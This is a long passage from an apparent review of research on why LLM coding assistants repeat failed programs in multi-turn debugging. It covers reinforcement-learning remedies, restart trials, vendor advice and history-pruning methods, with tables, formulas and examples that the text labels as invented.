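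Before training, the models often returned the same program even though the feedback identified the errors, and any changes they made were usually very small. After training, they made larger edits from one program to the next and fixed every category of error more often, including wrong outputs, crashes and timeouts.

The model received a reward of 1 if its final program passed all the tests, including hidden ones, and -1 if it didn't. Each response without valid code reduced the reward by 0.2. There was no penalty for repetition, but a copy of a failed program can't pass, so the model could get a higher reward by changing it.

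Gehring and colleagues compared this with training on single answers. The table gives the share of test problems solved with three programs allowed.

| Model | Training | Separate attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | single answers | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | conversations | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none added | 25.9% | 27.5% |
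| Llama 3.1 70B | single answers | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | conversations | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Training on conversations improved the 8B model's score only when the model received feedback, and lowered its score on separate attempts. Without the training, feedback hardly helped either model. GPT-4o also did slightly better with separate attempts (25.3%) than with feedback (24.3%).

These results also limit the claim that training on single answers causes repetition. Such training did not reduce either Llama model's score with feedback, and it raised the 70B model's score by more than five points. The models may still have repeated themselves more often, but if so, they did not solve fewer problems overall.

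More varied programs could explain part of the improvement, since a model that stops copying gets three real chances instead of one. To check whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired their programs much less reliably, but their chance of solving a problem at least once in ten runs fell only slightly. The trained models therefore seem to have benefited from both variety and accurate feedback.

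In one example, the trained 70B model had to find the largest remainder when dividing one whole number by another, with both numbers between given limits. For limits of 8 and 26, the answer is 12. Its first program halved 26 and returned 13. The second tried every possible divisor, which was correct but would have taken about two minutes on the largest visible test. The only feedback was that execution had taken too long. The third program used a divisor just above half the upper limit (26 divided by 14 leaves 12) and passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 received similar timeout notices for its tree program but did not find a faster method in ten attempts.

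Fine-tuning on examples of successful debugging was far less effective. The researchers collected 313,639 conversations in which Llama 3.1 70B eventually solved a problem, and fine-tuned both models on the final programs. Neither model solved more of the test problems afterward. Fine-tuning also had weak results in the Gemini experiments.

### Rewarding the route to a fix

Later methods try to give the model a more useful signal than whether the final program passed. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, start from the observation that a program's correctness depends on the problem, not on the model's earlier attempts. A model can therefore go directly from any failed attempt to a correct program.

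μCode collects all the programs that a model has written for a problem and uses a second model to score them. It then trains the first model to produce the best-scoring program at every point in every conversation. In the median example, the model would practise writing the averaging line after one failed answer, after two, and so on. If this works, the model should learn not to write another wrong program just because its earlier ones failed.

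A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with μCode kept gaining accuracy over three turns, while models trained by other methods improved only marginally after the first. These figures were obtained by using the scoring model to choose the best of five programs on each turn. Without it, the results were mixed. On HumanEval, μCode raised the 1B model's score from 29.3% to 35.4% but lowered an 8B model's score from 60.4% to 57.9%. One reason for caution about the underlying idea is that, although the correct program doesn't depend on the conversation, the clues a model needs to find it may.

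*MURPHY* (2025) describes a method that rewards failed programs when they lead to a fix. For each problem, the model writes several programs, then several repairs of each one that fails. If a program scores 0.5 for passing half its tests, but one of its repairs passes them all, the method raises the original program's score to 1 because its failure gave the model useful feedback. A failed program whose repairs all do worse keeps its original score.

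With three attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 solved about six percentage points more HumanEval problems than with the best competing training method. With five attempts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 4.2 points above its best competitor on LiveCodeBench's hard problems. For OLMo 2, crediting a program with its best repair also worked much better than using the average of its repairs (52.2% against 41.9% on HumanEval). Using the best repair could reward some programs for a lucky fix, but first attempts suffered little, scoring at most 1.3 points below those of the best alternative.

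These gains are in the number of problems solved. They suggest that models can learn to recover from failures, but they don't measure how often the trained models still return the same program.

### Contextual inertia

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning when a user supplies new information or a correction. They had GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer and judge the cause. GPT-4o attributed 70–90% of the errors to the model's earlier answers and the rest to a fresh mistake in the final turn. Some of the earlier answers were wrong, and others were reasonable at the time but misleading once the user had said more.

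The sample included only problems that the model got right more than 70% of the time when it had all the information in one message, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail because a problem is too hard. The figure may also overstate the effect of earlier answers, because a judge that sees the same mistake in two consecutive answers will attribute the second mistake to the first, when the model might have made it anyway. When Li and colleagues removed models' earlier answers, the models recovered only about a seventh of the performance they had lost, although that experiment did not select its problems in the same way.

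Xingwu Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the previous answer. The ratings were about equally high whether the conversation ended in a correct answer or a wrong one. The models were apparently no more likely to abandon bad reasoning than good reasoning.

Their training uses the model's own behaviour outside the conversation as a guide. They first select conversations in which the model does worse than it would if the user had put everything in one message. The model then writes several new final answers and earns a reward for each correct one. It also earns a smaller bonus for an answer that the original model would have been likely to write in response to the single message. For an answer with tokens $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the bonus is proportional to

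$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(m_t \mid x, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n},$$

where $x$ is the single message with all the information, $m_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probability for the next token. This is a geometric average, so a long answer doesn't score lower merely because it has more tokens. The bonus is too small for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one.

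All the training problems were school maths. The code tests used requests that arrived in pieces, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. In the maths tests below, the user began with some wrong facts and corrected them over several turns. "Correctness only" means reinforcement learning on the same kind of conversation without the bonus.

| Model | Code: before | Code: correctness only | Code: with bonus | Corrected maths: before | Corrected maths: correctness only | Corrected maths: with bonus |
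|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0% | 19.0% | 25.6% | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

The models improved on code even though they had practised only maths, which suggests that they learned something about handling a conversation as well as about solving maths problems. The gain was large for Qwen3 4B but only about four to seven points for the others.

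The bonus mattered much less when the user made corrections. Most of the improvement in that case came from training the model on conversations and rewarding the right answer. Even these corrections differ from a bug report, because the user was correcting the question, not pointing out a mistake in the model's answer.

After training, final answers still followed earlier reasoning closely in conversations that had been going well, but less closely in those that had been going badly. This is better than teaching a model to ignore its history, since deleting earlier answers lowered code scores in Li and colleagues' experiment. Xingwu Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model can solve the problem when it has all the information in one message. If the model can't find a bug in a fresh conversation, it has no better behaviour to imitate.

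### Why one study found little benefit

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from the "Try Again" study in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to train the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model either on single answers or on conversations in which it was told when it was wrong. With eight attempts and feedback, both versions solved about the same number of problems. Without feedback, the version trained on conversations did worse.

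Qiang Liu and colleagues object that the earlier study gave the model trained on conversations five attempts in sequence, but gave the model trained on single answers five separate attempts. This is a fair criticism of the headline gain of 14%. But Licheng Liu and colleagues also tested both kinds of model with five turns, and training on conversations still gave a relative improvement of more than 6% at its best.

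The choice of problems probably explains much of the disagreement. In "Try Again", training this same Qwen model on conversations raised its score by 8.8 points on the main maths set, but by only 2.3 points on GSM8K, from 93.0% to 95.3%. The model already solved nearly all the GSM8K problems, so better second attempts couldn't add much.

The rewards differed too. None of the three training methods that Qiang Liu and colleagues tried penalised repeated answers. Two gave the same reward for a correct answer however late it came, so they did little to encourage a correct first answer. The third gave smaller rewards for later answers, and the model trained that way had a smaller drop in performance when it had to answer without feedback.

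The results of Qiang Liu and colleagues may even fit the idea that training on single answers leads to repetition. They tested at temperature zero, where eight separate attempts at the same prompt should be identical and so count as one. The model trained on single answers did about as well with eight separate attempts as with eight turns of feedback. The seven extra turns therefore seem to have helped it very little, as would happen if it kept giving the same answer. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the similar scores as a sign that earlier wrong answers contain little useful information.

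A model told that its answer to a maths problem is wrong can simply redo the calculation, and its old working may not help. Debugging often gives the model more information, because a failing test can reveal something the original request left out. In one version of RLEF training, the model received no test results, only the message "Give it another try". The Llama 8B model then solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% when training included the results. The version without results also kept asking for new programs even after the visible tests had passed, so the results weren't the only difference. Even so, the negative result for bare "try again" messages probably shouldn't discourage anyone from training models on real test output.

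### Training in current products

Qiang Liu and colleagues describe the openly available reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen series as trained on single answers. Such models don't always get stuck, though. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60% of its Python errors with all its failed programs in its context.

They also distinguish between steps and turns. A coding agent may run tests and revise a program many times before it answers the user, and all those steps belong to one turn. A company could therefore train a model extensively on fixing failed programs without ever including a user who returns to say that the finished program is still broken.

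Google DeepMind developed SCoRe on Gemini, and Meta developed RLEF on Llama, so it is plausible that related training has reached their products, but the papers don't establish that it has. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of their gains is a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a leading model today.

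## Trials of starting a new conversation

Programmers can't retrain the model, but they can start a new conversation. This should break the loop if failed code in the history is causing it, but not if the model can't find the bug. A fair test has to allow the same number of attempts whether the programmer restarts or continues, because restarting also gives the model another try.

Before their work on execution traces, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) worked out when each model should start a new conversation, then tested whether restarting at that point solved more problems. *Scientific Reports* published this study, *The Debugging Decay Index*, in December 2025 under the title *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*.

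### How the index sets a restart point

Adnan and Kuhn gave 18 models up to six attempts at each HumanEval exercise, a first program and five repairs. They calculated how effective each attempt was and fitted a curve of exponential decay,

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $E_0$ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, $E(t)$ is the effectiveness after $t$ repairs, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. A higher $\lambda$ means that repairs lose their value faster. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

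To find a restart point, the user picks the largest acceptable loss, $\theta$ percent. Setting $E(t)$ to the remaining share of $E_0$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_\theta = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{100}{100-\theta}\right)}{\lambda},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Llama 3.1 8B had a decay rate of 1.1142. For a loss of 50%, the formula gives $0.693/1.1142 = 0.62$, so the model should restart after one attempt. For a loss of 80%, it gives $1.609/1.1142 = 1.44$, so the model should restart after two.

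### Decay without a trap

A falling curve looks like evidence that the conversation is wearing the model down, but the same curve appears when the history does no harm at all. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On every attempt it has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 easy ones and a 2% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Attempt | New solutions | Share of the unsolved problems |
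|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31% |
| 2 | 13 | 19% |
| 3 | 6 | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 6% |

Though the model is exactly as good on the fourth attempt as on the first, its results get worse because it solves most of the easy problems early and leaves the hard ones. Adnan and Kuhn adjust their data to isolate the effect of each attempt, but the last column shows that even dividing by the number of unsolved problems doesn't remove the decline.

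New solutions in this example decline at a rate of roughly 0.8, close to the rates Adnan and Kuhn found for several real models. Someone following the index would therefore restart early, but the restart would achieve nothing because every attempt is already independent of the others.

A low decay rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. Llama 2 7B had the lowest, 0.12, but it had little effectiveness to lose, since it solved 3.7% of the exercises on its first attempt and 11% after six.

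The results after the restarts are better evidence. In Adnan and Kuhn's plots, effectiveness jumps when the model starts again. In the invented example it would not, because the model would be retrying the same hard problems with the same low odds of success.

### Nine models with six attempts each

In the restart trial, Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation at the calculated point and gave the model only the original problem statement. The model still had six attempts in total. The table shows the share of the 164 exercises that each model solved.

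| Model | Restart point, θ = 50 / θ = 80 | No restart | Restart at θ = 50 | Restart at θ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 2 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1 / 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1 / 2 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 / 2 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 / 3 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 2 / 3 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
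| Mistral Instruct | 2 / 4 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 / 4 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Codestral 22B | 3 / 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

Restarting came out ahead in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The two small falls, for Devstral and Codestral at θ = 50, each amount to a single exercise. (The paper's text describes six models that all improved, but its table has these nine.)

Many of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. When Arimbur ran Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly on the same exercises with identical prompts, its first-attempt scores differed by up to three percentage points, or about five exercises. The gains at θ = 50 were well above that for Llama 3.1 8B (16 exercises), Mistral (14), DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (13) and CodeGemma (9).

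Codestral's result at θ = 80 also hints at the noise. Its restart point comes after five repairs, the most the budget allows, so by the paper's definition it had no attempts left for a fresh start. Yet it solved four more exercises than it did without a restart. Either Adnan and Kuhn counted the first program as an attempt, which would leave one try after the restart, or the gain had nothing to do with restarting.

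The larger gains suggest that inability to solve the exercises doesn't explain every failure. Llama 3.1 8B left 45 exercises unsolved when it continued the conversation and 29 when it started a new one, about a third fewer. Starting a new conversation also halved DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 26 failures. The models solved these additional exercises without the error messages they had previously received. But nearly two thirds of Llama's failures remained after the restart, which is consistent with the model being unable to solve them.

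It is less clear why the restarts worked. A restart removes the failed code, but it also has the model write a new program instead of repairing the old one. Gu and colleagues found that models are often better at writing programs than at repairing them. Adnan and Kuhn did not test six separate attempts, so their trial can't show whether any repairs were worth making before the restart. In Arimbur's experiment, independent resampling also beat repair for Llama 3.1 8B.

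The index may be little better than a fixed rule. Adnan and Kuhn credit the timing of the restarts, but they didn't compare the calculated points with a fixed rule. At θ = 50, the formula put the restart after one, two or three attempts for the nine models in the trial, so "restart after two failed fixes" would be nearly the same advice. The earlier restart was better for six models and the later one for three.

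The results may also not apply to the models programmers now use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every exercise within two attempts, so a restart could not improve its results and there were too few data points to fit a curve. The curve fitted poorly for GPT-4, CodeLlama and Llama 2, though the restart trial included none of them. Adnan and Kuhn acknowledge that the rates depend on the set of problems, so a restart point calculated on short exercises may be wrong for a bug in a large project.

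### When restarting beats continuing

Whether a restart is worthwhile depends on how often conversations lock into a repeat and how much the feedback helps when they don't. Some invented numbers show how the two trade off. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the user will allow six attempts. Six independent tries solve

$$1 - 0.85^6 \approx 62\%.$$

Now suppose the user continues one conversation instead, and half of the conversations whose first program fails lock into that program for good. The other half carry on with a 15% chance per attempt. The share solved is

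$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.85^5) \approx 39\%.$$

Better feedback can't close this gap. Even if it made the second attempt succeed in every conversation that didn't lock, the total would only reach $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.5 = 57.5\%$.

Continuing wins when there are few lock-ins and the feedback is informative. If only 10% of the failing conversations lock, and feedback doubles the chance of each repair to 30%, continuing solves

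$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.9 \times (1 - 0.7^5) \approx 79\%.$$

With feedback this useful, continuing works better than restarting as long as fewer than about a third of the failing conversations lock into a loop. A user who restarts could do even better by carrying the useful part of the feedback into the new conversation. If including just the failing test gives each new conversation a 30% chance of success, five restarts after the first failure raise the overall chance to about 86%.

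These calculations assume that every problem has the same odds, which makes restarting look more effective than it may be. A 15% average could also come from a model that has a 60% chance on a quarter of the problems and no chance on the rest. Six independent tries would then solve 25% of the problems, compared with 20% for continuing with half of the failures locked. Restarting still helps, but the model could not have solved most of the failed problems in any number of tries. The 36-fold difference between tasks in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests that real problems are closer to this uneven distribution than to equal odds.

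Nobody seems to have measured the lock-in rate needed for these calculations. The closest figure is that study's 49% repeat rate with the full history, but it excludes programs the models fixed, and some of those loops occurred on tasks where a restart would also have failed.

### Restarting to get different patches

In *CigaR*, Hidvégi, Etemadi and colleagues (2024) built restarts into an automatic repair tool, partly because repeated patches waste tokens. The tool used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and requested up to 50 patches per call. If no patches passed the tests, the next prompt listed earlier failures, grouped by error message, and asked for better ones. After ten unsuccessful calls, the tool discarded every patch and started again from its first prompt.

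To see whether restarting produced new code, Hidvégi and colleagues looked at five of the hardest bugs that the tool eventually got past, which had taken 85 to 119 calls. The number of distinct patches jumped after every restart, then rose slowly until the next one. A list of failed patches apparently made GPT-3.5 less likely to write anything new, the opposite of what Xia and Zhang had hoped for when designing ChatRepair.

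Two details weaken this a little. A patch counted as distinct if its text differed at all from earlier patches, so near-copies would count. The later prompts were also full of old patches, which may have left less room under the token limit for new ones.

The number of bugs with a patch that passed the tests also rose, from 287 of 429 in the first round to 310 after three rounds and 337 after twelve. There was no comparison run with the same number of calls and no restarts, so the extra attempts alone could account for the rise. The number of bugs with a patch that matched the developers' own fix rose much less, from 163 to 170 and then to 171. (The paper prints 145 as the first-round total, but the two parts of that total, 64 and 99, add up to 163.) Some patches that don't match will still be correct, since there is often more than one way to fix a bug.

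CigaR also used 73% fewer tokens than a rebuilt version of ChatRepair. That comparison is weak evidence about restarts, because ChatRepair restarts too. Hidvégi and colleagues attribute the difference on bugs that both tools fixed mostly to how the tools collected alternative patches after finding one that passed. ChatRepair made up to 199 further calls, while CigaR made five and requested many patches in each.

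Restarting with the same prompt produces a different program only by chance, and at temperature zero it should produce the same answer again. *Blueprint2Code* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, in which the system ranks several plans before writing any code. After five failed repairs, the system drops the current plan and starts again from the next-best one. A user can do something similar by asking for a different algorithm in the new conversation.

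### What the companies advise

The companies that sell coding assistants disagree about when to clear a conversation, and their guides give no data to support either view.

Anthropic gives the most specific rule in its guide to Claude Code, where it advises users to clear the session after two failed corrections of the same problem, then write a better first prompt using what they have learned. It says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. This may well be true, but both the session and the prompt change, so the effect of starting over can't be separated from the effect of the new prompt. The same problem applies to the four students in Geng and colleagues' study who restarted their projects with a different request. Anthropic also allows for letting the history build up when a user is deep in one complex problem.

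Cursor's *Working with agents* recommends continuing while the earlier messages are useful and starting fresh if the agent "keeps going in circles", even halfway through a feature. The user can refer to the old chat in the new one so that the agent can read the transcript. This recovers information that the user forgot to copy, but it could also put the failed programs back into the model's input.

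OpenAI's *Best practices*, the guide to its Codex agent, recommends staying in the same thread while working on the same problem because this preserves the "reasoning trail". If Codex makes the same mistake twice, the guide suggests asking it for a retrospective and adding the lesson to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex loads automatically. This works only if the model can diagnose its own mistake, which it has often already failed to do.

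A GitHub page mainly about keeping costs down lists debugging the same error over several prompts as a reason to continue a conversation with Copilot. GitHub's guide to writing prompts suggests deleting requests that didn't give the desired result, which removes the failures but keeps the rest of the chat.

The advice conflicts less than it first appears to. OpenAI and GitHub are mostly describing ordinary debugging, where each exchange makes some progress, while Anthropic and Cursor are describing a session that has stalled. The arithmetic is consistent with both, since continuing works better as long as feedback is helping, and restarting works better once the conversation is stuck. But someone who followed GitHub's rule literally would stay in a loop indefinitely.

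Anthropic's usage data might help settle the question, but its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, doesn't compare users who cleared a session with users who continued. It compares users by how well they seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, and everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

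Claude rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, and a user whose session is going badly may look less expert, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the gap suggests a limit to Anthropic's advice. Understanding why two corrections failed lets a user write a better first prompt, and without that understanding they may only be able to repeat the old request.

### What to carry into the new conversation

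Adnan and Kuhn restarted models with only the original problem. This loses little information on HumanEval, because each exercise's description is nearly complete. In a real project, restarting may discard a requirement that the user remembered on the third turn, an input that triggers the bug, or evidence that rules out a likely cause. An agent may also have to reread thousands of lines of the project.

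If the user pastes the original request into a new chat, the model is likely to make the original mistake, because nothing in its input has changed. The median request never mentioned lists of even length. A better opening message would be:

> Write a Python function that returns the median of a list. If the list has an even number of values, return the mean of the two middle ones. `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` must return 2.5 and `median([1, 2, 3])` must return 2.

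This includes everything the user learned from five failed answers but none of the code. It also puts the whole task in one message, which helped the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiments. The second test guards against a fix for even-length lists that breaks odd-length ones.

For a longer program, the user may want to add which causes the old conversation ruled out, for example that the sorting step works. Only causes that someone has checked are worth including, since the wrong diagnoses in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* led models to edit correct code. Any test output should come from the version of the program the model is about to see, because Gao and colleagues' outdated reports led models to break working code.

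When failed code is part of a project, it stays in the files after the user clears the chat. Workshop, a smaller vendor, advises users to save working code before they start a new conversation. If the recent edits made things worse, it makes sense to restore the last good version as well. Claude Code can do this from its rewind menu, which restores the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The menu undoes only changes the agent made with its file-editing tools. If the agent changed files by running commands, the user needs a version control system such as Git to undo those changes.

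## Trials of remedies that keep part of the conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the failed code, but it also discards the user's requirements and test results unless the user copies them over. Researchers have also tried removing only part of the history, or keeping several attempts and choosing which one to continue. Few of these trials involve a user who repeatedly reports the same failure, so most are indirect evidence about repetition loops.

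### Shortening or dropping the model's earlier answers

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, on coding, maths, writing and other subjects. Four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages again with the full history and with four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The table shows, for each shorter version, how many of the four models did about as well as they did with the full history.

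| What the model saw before the new message | What was missing | Models with similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of its answers | The text of its answers | 3 of 4 |
| The last exchange | Everything earlier | 3 of 4 |
| User messages | All its answers | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a loose standard here, because it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals. Still, the summaries often beat the full history. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that splits texts into segments, and later for a different function with its own name and inputs. The model wrote the second function when it was given summaries, but with the full history it only reworked the first.

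Summaries are attractive for debugging because they record what the model tried without giving it code to copy. Keeping only the last exchange loses that record. After the fourth answer in the median example, the model would see only `s[(n - 1) // 2]` and a complaint that the result is too low, with nothing to warn it against going back to `s[n // 2]`. But the model summarises its own answer, so the summary could describe a failed fix as "corrected the function for even-length lists".

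These results probably overstate how well removing earlier answers would work in debugging. About 36% of the later messages in these conversations made sense on their own, which a bug report rarely does. On messages that referred back, GPT-5.2 without its earlier answers won only about 30% of the comparisons. The judge didn't run any code. Li and colleagues, who could check whether programs worked, found that removing earlier answers lowered scores on code.

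Huang and colleagues also had a model identify answers made worse by something in an earlier answer. It flagged 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, including 30 that reused incorrect code. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, none of the problems in the three main categories came back. This suggests that length wasn't the cause, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't reuse code that is no longer in the conversation.

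### Resetting when the model becomes less certain

A different approach keeps the whole conversation until something seems to go wrong. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used a jump in the model's uncertainty as the signal. At each token, the entropy $H_i$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. ERGO averages this over the $n$ tokens of an answer and resets the conversation if the average has risen by more than a threshold $\tau$ since the previous answer:

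$$\bar H_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i, \qquad \bar H_t - \bar H_{t-1} > \tau.$$

In a reset, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, which starts a new conversation without any of the model's earlier answers. The tests used Laban and Hayashi's requests, which are split across several messages. The scores below are for code.

| Model | Whole request at once | Pieces, no resets | Pieces, with ERGO |
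|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 21.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 50.3% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4 | 48.4% | 39.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.7% | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 61.3% | 76.3% |

Resets can't explain all of the gains. Khalid and colleagues report that GPT-4o reset about once every 51 pieces, and a request had about six pieces, so at most around 12% of its conversations contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a failure into a success, GPT-4o's average over all five tasks would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24, from 51.4 to 75.6. At least half of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps a difference between the old runs and the new ones, since Khalid and colleagues took the first two columns from Laban and Hayashi's experiment and ran only the third themselves.

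Their comparison of reset schedules is more trustworthy, though it used only Llama 3.1 8B and left out code. On a task that involved calling other software, resets triggered by entropy raised the score by 12.5 points, resets every five pieces by 8.5, and random resets by 4.5. With 50 questions, those differences could easily be noise.

I would not expect this trigger to catch many repetition loops.

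ERGO detects rising uncertainty, but a model that keeps returning the same program is usually becoming more certain. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, each extra copy of a wrong answer made the models' answers less varied. A trigger for debugging might work better if it responded to a fall in entropy, or simply compared the new program with the old ones.

### Finding the misunderstanding

Resets throw out every answer, good or bad. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tried to find the misunderstanding that caused a failure and keep everything else. They worked mainly with a guessing game in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden item. Each reply rules out some items, so if the model misreads a reply, it can rule out the right item and never guess it.

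After a wrong guess, their method, Loci, considers every item that could still be the answer, including those the model has ruled out. If the answer were a penguin, for instance, any reading that excluded penguins must have been a mistake. The suspicion attached to reading $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)],$$

where $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is the answer, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the reading allows $x$ and 0 if it excludes it. Loci deletes a highly suspect reading, asks the user to confirm a moderately suspect one, and otherwise lets the game continue. Later readings stay in place.

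In free-form games played by Llama 3.1 8B, recovery with Loci took an average of 8.1 further steps, counting questions, checks and wrong guesses. Checking the most recent readings first took 20.2, and restarting took 41.8. In dialogues about structured requests such as hotel searches, restarting took only 3.2 steps, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Restarting takes fewer steps when the user can quickly repeat the information than when it took many questions to collect.

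Loci needs a complete list of possible answers, which doesn't exist for a program with an unknown bug. A user could try something similar by asking the model to list its assumptions and then checking each one by hand. In the median example, the faulty assumption is that the median is always an element of the list. Stellman recommends asking about assumptions, but this remedy is untested. The checking probably shouldn't be left to the model. Loci recovered in 41% fewer steps than a method in which Llama ranked its own likely misreadings, when both methods checked every suspect.

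### Repairing one program or trying another

After several failed attempts, the latest program is not necessarily the best one to keep repairing. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between repairing and replacing programs. An ordinary debugging chat, which repairs a single program over and over, is one extreme, and independent resampling is the other. The paper's system, SEIDR, can work between the two by writing a batch of programs, keeping the best few, and generating several repairs of each.

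The ranking method also matters. Suppose one median function works only for odd-length lists and another only for even-length lists. Ranking by average test score could fill the batch with near-copies of the first. One of SEIDR's ranking methods, lexicase selection, shuffles the tests and picks the program that does best on the first one, using later tests to break ties. Repeating this with new shuffles tends to keep both kinds of program, each of which contains half of the solution.

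With the small model Llama 3 8B, SEIDR solved an average of 84.2% of the HumanEval exercises in C++ within 100 programs. It solved 162 of the 164 exercises at least once across all runs, a much more generous measure.

Tanaka and Sato (2026), in *Understanding Scattered Forest Search*, offer some of the most direct evidence against always continuing from the latest program. They had GPT-4o mini revise its latest program up to 15 times and checked how often the program up for revision had already appeared in the run. They fitted the results with

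$$q_t = 1 - e^{-\tau t},$$

where $t$ is the program's position in the run. The fitted $\tau$ was about 0.15 on HumanEval and 0.10 on the competition problems of CodeContests. By the fifth program, the curve gives a repeat rate of 53% on HumanEval and 40% on CodeContests. By the fifteenth, the rates are 89% and 78%. The model saw only the latest program and an instruction for repairing it, so this is another case of heavy repetition without a conversation history. Some of the repeats may have been harmless, because the model wrote its own tests, and a correct program can fail a wrong test.

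In their alternative, iterative refinement of repair instructions (IRRI), the model writes five starting programs. It proposes a repair for one of them, applies it, runs the tests and writes notes on how the repair went. The notes guide the next repair, which again starts from one of the five originals, never from a failed revision. IRRI performed about as well as Scattered Forest Search, a more complicated method, and used 6–12% fewer tokens with GPT-4o mini on three benchmarks.

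Scattered Forest Search can revise its own revisions, but it rarely succeeded that way. On CodeContests, 58% of its first correct programs were among the starting programs, 42% were one revision away, and none were further away. This suggests that going back to an earlier program is often a reasonable use of the next attempt. It doesn't prove that a second revision is useless, because the method tries few long chains of revisions, and mostly on hard problems.

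### Choosing an edit before writing the program

Some methods use test results to decide which program to revise next. REx, which Hao Tang and colleagues published in 2024, favours programs that pass more tests and have had fewer failed revisions, with some randomness so that other programs also get revised. In the median example, REx can't use test results to distinguish the first answer from the fourth, because both pass and fail the same tests.

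Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a small model to compare proposed edits instead. In their method, CodeTriage, a repair model reads the test output, explains the failure and describes three possible edits in words. It doesn't write any new code yet. The small model reads the same material and estimates the chance that each edit will lead to a working program within one step, two steps, and so on. With $b$ steps available, an edit's score is the average of those chances:

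$$s = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{m=1}^{b} F(m),$$

where $F(m)$ is the chance of a fix within $m$ steps. The average favours edits that are likely to work soon. For the first median function, the estimates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Proposed edit | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the element at `(n - 1) // 2` | 5% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 0.30 |
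| Average the two middle values of an even-length list | 80% | 85% | 90% | 93% | 0.87 |
| Convert the values to decimals before sorting | 1% | 10% | 20% | 29% | 0.15 |

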